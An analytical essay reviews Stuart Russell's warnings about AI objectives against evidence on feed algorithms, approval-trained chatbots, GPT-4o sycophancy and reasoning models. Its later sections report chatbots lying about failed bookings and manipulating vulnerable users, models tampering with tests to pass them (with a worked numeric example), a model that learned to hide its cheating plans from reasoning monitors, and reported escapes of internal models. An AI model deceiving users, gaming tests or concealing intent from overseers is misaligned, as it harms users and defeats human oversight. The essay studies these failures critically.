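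The researchers have a simple and rather convincing explanation for the asymmetry. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those accounts, so they kept seeing the posts even with the algorithm off. This would also help explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect when they removed the algorithm. However, only 24 per cent of participants had been on the chronological feed, which users had to choose themselves, and these people may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

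This is the best evidence so far that a commercial feed, as its owner ran it, shifts what people believe, but it only partly fits Russell's account. The users moved in one political direction, on particular issues, and did not become more hostile to the other party. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether the users became more predictable. Following new accounts is also an ordinary way for people to change their minds, and it requires no strategy by the software.

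Russell's research centre led the longest of these experiments. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five versions of the feeds. Changes included promoting compassionate or well-reasoned posts, demoting insults and outrage, and adding news from reliable outlets. Across all five versions, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. Polarisation was one of ten outcomes they had chosen in advance, and support for partisan violence, empathy for opponents and knowledge of the news did not measurably change. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

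An effect of 0.027 SD is far too small for the 2020 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues to have ruled out, so the results don't really conflict. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its feed for everyone, since their extension did not work on phones and could not change what people chose to post. That is plausible, but an experiment that changes the feed only for scattered individuals cannot confirm it.

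The changes in time spent on the platforms are more interesting for Russell's argument. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds, on X. If X's software had learned to change people over the long run to keep them engaged, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to increase their time on the platform by promoting more civil posts and reliable news. The result suggests a cruder system than the one Russell describes in the lecture, but it isn't decisive, because X may not be maximising time and the extension worked only on desktop computers.

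*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) describes how a crude system could still go wrong. The study compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts that people followed broadly matched their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts ran slightly against users' values (−0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

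Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the reason the feed works against its users' values. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply in order to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. On this explanation, a user who argues with a post is shown more posts to argue with. The researchers have not tested whether this loop is the cause, and replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement they recorded. If they are right, the feed works against users' values because X weighted replies too heavily, without any plan to change those values.

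### Chatbots trained on user approval

The clearest signs of software learning to manipulate its users come from chatbots. Developers can train a chatbot on its users' ratings, which makes the objective approval rather than clicks. The reward also comes sooner, since a flattering or dishonest answer can win a good rating within one conversation.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). After training on the users' ratings, a chatbot would claim to have made a booking that had failed, or encourage a harmful habit in someone who wanted encouragement. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they wrote and manipulate them. It behaved well with almost everyone else, so a spot check would probably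 have missed the problem. Filtering the worst conversations out of the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

As with the simulated feed, the researchers built users who could be fooled and then found that the trained chatbot fooled them. But the researchers didn't instruct the chatbot to look for vulnerable people; it learned that tactic from the ratings alone. No experiment on a real feed has shown this part of Russell's story. The chatbot only had to find the people who would reward bad behaviour, without changing what anyone wanted.

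A milder version reached the public a few months later, on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Tests before release had looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

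This was a misspecified objective in a product with hundreds of millions of users. People were able to correct it within days because the flattery was easy to see and share. A drift of a tenth of a standard deviation in someone's political views is much harder to notice. Gauthier and colleagues needed nearly 5,000 volunteers to detect one, and they published the result more than two years after the experiment. X could have changed its algorithm many times by then.

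## Public reception, and the argument after ChatGPT

The press in 2021 mostly took Russell's account of social media on trust. A month before the broadcast, Nicola Davis (2021) interviewed him for The Guardian in *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’* and reported his view that the algorithms were "brainwashing" users so that their behaviour became more predictable. The headline came from his answer when asked whether success had spooked AI researchers. He thought it had, and compared them with physicists who had worked out how much energy atoms contain but always stressed that this was theoretical, "and then it happened and they weren't ready for it". AI researchers had spent most of their history "mostly failing to get stuff to work", and now they had to "grow up very quickly". He wanted a code of conduct, legislation and treaties, and he hoped other countries would adopt a planned EU ban on machines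 that pass themselves off as people. The Guardian's leader writers also called for regulation before the lecture went out.

Reviewers liked Russell. The New Statesman's critic found the lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying", repeated the passage on recommender systems and treated the matter as settled, adding that everyone had witnessed the results. Russell hoped that people would think the problem through in time, but the Herald's radio columnist was less hopeful. The columnist wrote that it "depends on who is doing the thinking", since Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had just talked about Peppa Pig in a speech to business leaders.

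The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) published a more sober version of the same worry, addressed to policy-makers. Its commentator thought that people debate today's narrow AI and a distant general-purpose AI as if nothing would happen in between, although decisions made now limit what governments can do later. The commentator asked whether the decisions of governments, businesses or citizens would prevail, and whose technical standards would be adopted. The commentator also asked whether public services would use AI to improve results or to cut costs, how likely failures and criminal uses were, and how to plan for unforeseen effects. Russell seemed to the commentator too optimistic about international cooperation, because the United States and China are competing and most poorer countries have little say.

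AI researchers published little in response. Adrian Hilton, who directs an AI institute at the University of Surrey, responded to the third lecture, on work, rather than the first. In University of Surrey's *Teamwork between people and machines crucial to future of AI* (2021), he objected to its "implied assumption that we will lose control to machines", arguing that people can design AI so that humans have the final say on questions of value. Russell presented his own design for this on air a week later. The published response is therefore mostly press comment, which doesn't show how many people listened or what AI researchers thought. Hardly any press commentators asked what evidence Russell had about social media. Prospect's review was unusual in raising Pinker's and Ball's objections.

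### Corporations as machines with one objective

John Naughton, the Observer's technology columnist, admired the lecture and argued that people who do not expect to meet a superintelligent machine in their lifetime already live among them, in the form of corporations. In his view, a large company's employees together have far more intelligence than any one person, and often more than a government. The company has immense resources and can outlive everyone who works for it. Its one overriding objective is to maximise value for its shareholders, and it will pursue this whatever the damage to society, democracy or the planet.

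Naughton's example was Facebook. In an internal memo in June 2016, the executive Andrew Bosworth wrote that connecting people justified all the company's work on growth, including its questionable ways of importing users' contacts. Naughton had already made the general argument in *We already know what it’s like to live under Artificial Intelligences*, published in The Observer. The Cambridge political scientist David Runciman had extended it to states in the podcast *Superintelligence Already Rules the World*, telling Azhar (2020) that people had lived with artificial decision-making machines for hundreds of years.

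The comparison works better for objectives than for intelligence. Russell told his audience that it makes no sense to talk about the IQ of a machine, and adding up the IQs of a company's employees makes little more sense. The memo is also awkward evidence, because Bosworth was writing about growth, not shareholder value, and after it leaked in 2018 he said he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it. And unlike a machine that did all of a company's work, a company depends on employees, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a reporter. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had passed thousands of the company's internal documents to regulators and journalists months before the broadcast.

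Russell had anticipated the comparison. According to the World Socialist Movement, he mentioned in the first lecture that people call corporations profit-maximising algorithms, but thought it silly to blame them because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". In his view, people who dislike the results should change the rules. This is a fair answer as long as companies cannot prevent the change.

Russell has since moved closer to Naughton's view on that point. Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that decades of warnings about stifling innovation had "lulled" governments "into inactivity", leaving AI less regulated than sandwiches. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) described attempts during the drafting of the EU's AI Act to define general-purpose AI systems as not AI, which would have left them unregulated. He compared the money at stake to a magnet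 whose pull grows as the goal gets closer.

Gairola (2026) reported in *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human'* that by February 2026 Russell thought the heads of the big AI companies understood the danger but felt trapped by pressure from investors. A company in that position is quite close to what Naughton described. Russell still concludes that governments must change the rules, but he no longer makes it sound easy.

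### Russell's argument since 2022

In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Russell joined Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others in signing an open letter calling for a pause in developing more advanced AI. He explained on a World Economic Forum podcast that people would have to keep power for ever over machines more powerful than themselves, and added, "That's a good trick if you can do it." The BBC brought him back that May for a programme on recent developments.

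Russell's opinion of language models rose, but he still had reservations. In 2021 he had called their grasp of language parrot-like. After OpenAI released GPT-4, a commentary in Crikey credited him with seeing the "first sparks" of general intelligence in it. Yet in the 2024 talk he said that large language models "may be a detour" and that making them bigger was not the answer. Peter Norvig, his textbook co-author, thought that researchers already had the basic template, as the Wright brothers did for the aeroplane. Companies have kept building from that template, and so far Norvig's guess looks better than Russell's.

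Russell's remedy has changed more. In the lectures he asked what objective people should give a machine. By the end of 2023 he was asking for proof of safety. The full title of the London Futurists podcast episode *Don't try to make AI safe* includes his new slogan, "instead, make safe AI". In the 2024 talk he likened the usual approach to waiting for an alien spaceship to land and then trying to make its contents harmless. He wants developers to build AI from parts they understand and to prove in advance that it will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Computer chips would check the proof and would not run software without one.

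Red lines are easier to define than "safe", but some are still vague. A computer can detect a copied file, whereas the danger of chemistry advice depends on who is asking and what they already know. Nobody can prove that a large language model won't cross a red line, so a rule requiring that proof would amount to banning the technology. Russell seems content with that. He imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds instead of building aeroplanes, failed its safety tests because the birds ate the passengers, and then lobbied to get rid of the tests. Researchers working on his own alternative had a machine that worked out what a *Minecraft* player was building and helped, but he admitted that it was "still some distance away" from replacing ChatGPT.

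He has kept to this position in 2026, with variations:

- In January, in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies must prove their systems are safe and benefit people, while conceding that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.
- In June he told *Der Spiegel* that the safeguards might take ten years to establish and that development should pause in the meantime, according to osna.fm's *AI Apocalypse Warning*.
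- In October he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and asked for compulsory state certification instead, as InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported. This fits with his call for a pause if what he dislikes is leaving the pace to companies.
- In November he turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. He suggested building a security lock into chips, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

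He also told the October interviewer that he regretted using the word "alignment" in 2014, because people take it to mean a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. The remedy he proposed in the lectures already relied on the machine being uncertain about what people want, so his wording has changed more than his view. In November he added that a machine that lacks information should put humanity's interests before those of its user. That partly answers the old question of whose preferences count, but the machine would still have to judge what humanity's interests are.

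The public argument has also changed. In August 2026 he wrote about an open letter from 1,367 researchers and engineers, mainly at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to AInauten's *Experts are warning*, he argued that people could no longer dismiss catastrophic risk as a fringe concern. The signatures are evidence that the worry is common inside the laboratories, though not that it is correct.

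### Whether language models fit the standard model

In the first stage of training, a language model learns from text, without a destination to reach or a game to win. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word the writer used. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty over a very large body of text.

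This is technically a fixed objective, but it fits Russell's argument poorly. Midas's machine could always score higher by turning more food into gold. A model trained on a fixed collection of human writing scores best by predicting how people write, and changing the world would not raise its score. The theorem about missing features therefore does not obviously apply to it. A critic can fairly object that the standard model describes chess programs and route planners but not the systems that made AI famous after 2022.

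Russell partly agrees. He said in the 2024 talk that large language models "are not optimizing a fixed objective", but he thinks this makes matters worse. People write in pursuit of goals, and the simplest way for a program to imitate them may be to acquire something like their goals. It will then pursue those goals for itself instead of helping people to achieve theirs. His example was chatbots that had tried to persuade users to marry them, "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal". The lecture's concern was that people would choose the wrong objective, whereas in this newer argument nobody chooses it. By June 2026 he was saying that developers did not know what goals their systems had.

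This reasoning has a gap. A model that imitates millions of people with conflicting goals has to represent all those goals, but it need not hold any of them for long, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. A marriage proposal may be part of a role that ends with the conversation. Russell's argument requires goals that last, since the robot in his coffee example gains by disabling its off switch only because it has the same goal before and after someone reaches for the switch. Imitation alone gives little reason to expect a model to keep a goal in this way.

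Developers do not stop at imitation, though. In later training they have the model attempt tasks, score the results and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score may come from people's ratings, as with the chatbots trained on user approval, or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. This is reinforcement learning, and the standard model describes it well. One common recipe is to maximise

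expected score − β × D,

where D measures how far the model's behaviour has drifted from that of the original imitator, and β sets the price of drifting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the imitator cheats on 1 per cent of programming tasks by tampering with the test. Cheating always scores 1, while an honest attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time and so scores 0.4 on average. The best policy under the formula multiplies the odds of cheating by e^(0.6/β). If β is 0.5, the trained model cheats on about 3 per cent of tasks, and if β is 0.1, on about 80 per cent. Nobody asked for cheating in either case, but the score didn't rule it out, and a smaller penalty for drifting from the imitator led to more of it.

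A current chatbot is thus partly an imitator and partly a maximiser of scores, and the second part has grown. Two months after Russell's talk, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems, and other laboratories soon released similar models. The standard model probably describes the systems of 2026 better than it described the first ChatGPT. Russell was using it again in October 2026, including the King Midas example.

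### Reward hacking

If later training brings back the old problem, models trained this way should show *reward hacking*, and they do. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks learned to make the tests pass without solving the tasks.

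The model often stated its plan to cheat in the reasoning it wrote before answering. In a further experiment, the researchers penalised a model for such statements. It learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning but still cheated often, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working.

This is a misspecified objective in a leading laboratory, and it matters for correction because people can't correct what they don't notice. It is still far from loss of control, since a model that cheats on a task does so in a test that people set up and can end. Neither experiment shows a model disabling its off switch to protect a goal.

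The Center for AI Safety's August 2026 newsletter, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports escaped models and a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. These events come closer to Russell's fear, though escaping containment does not yet make a model impossible to stop. In September OpenAI disclosed six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

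Soon afterwards OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown it to be deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI could act before the model's release because the deception showed up in tests, but the experiment by Baker and colleagues shows that training can make such behaviour harder to see.
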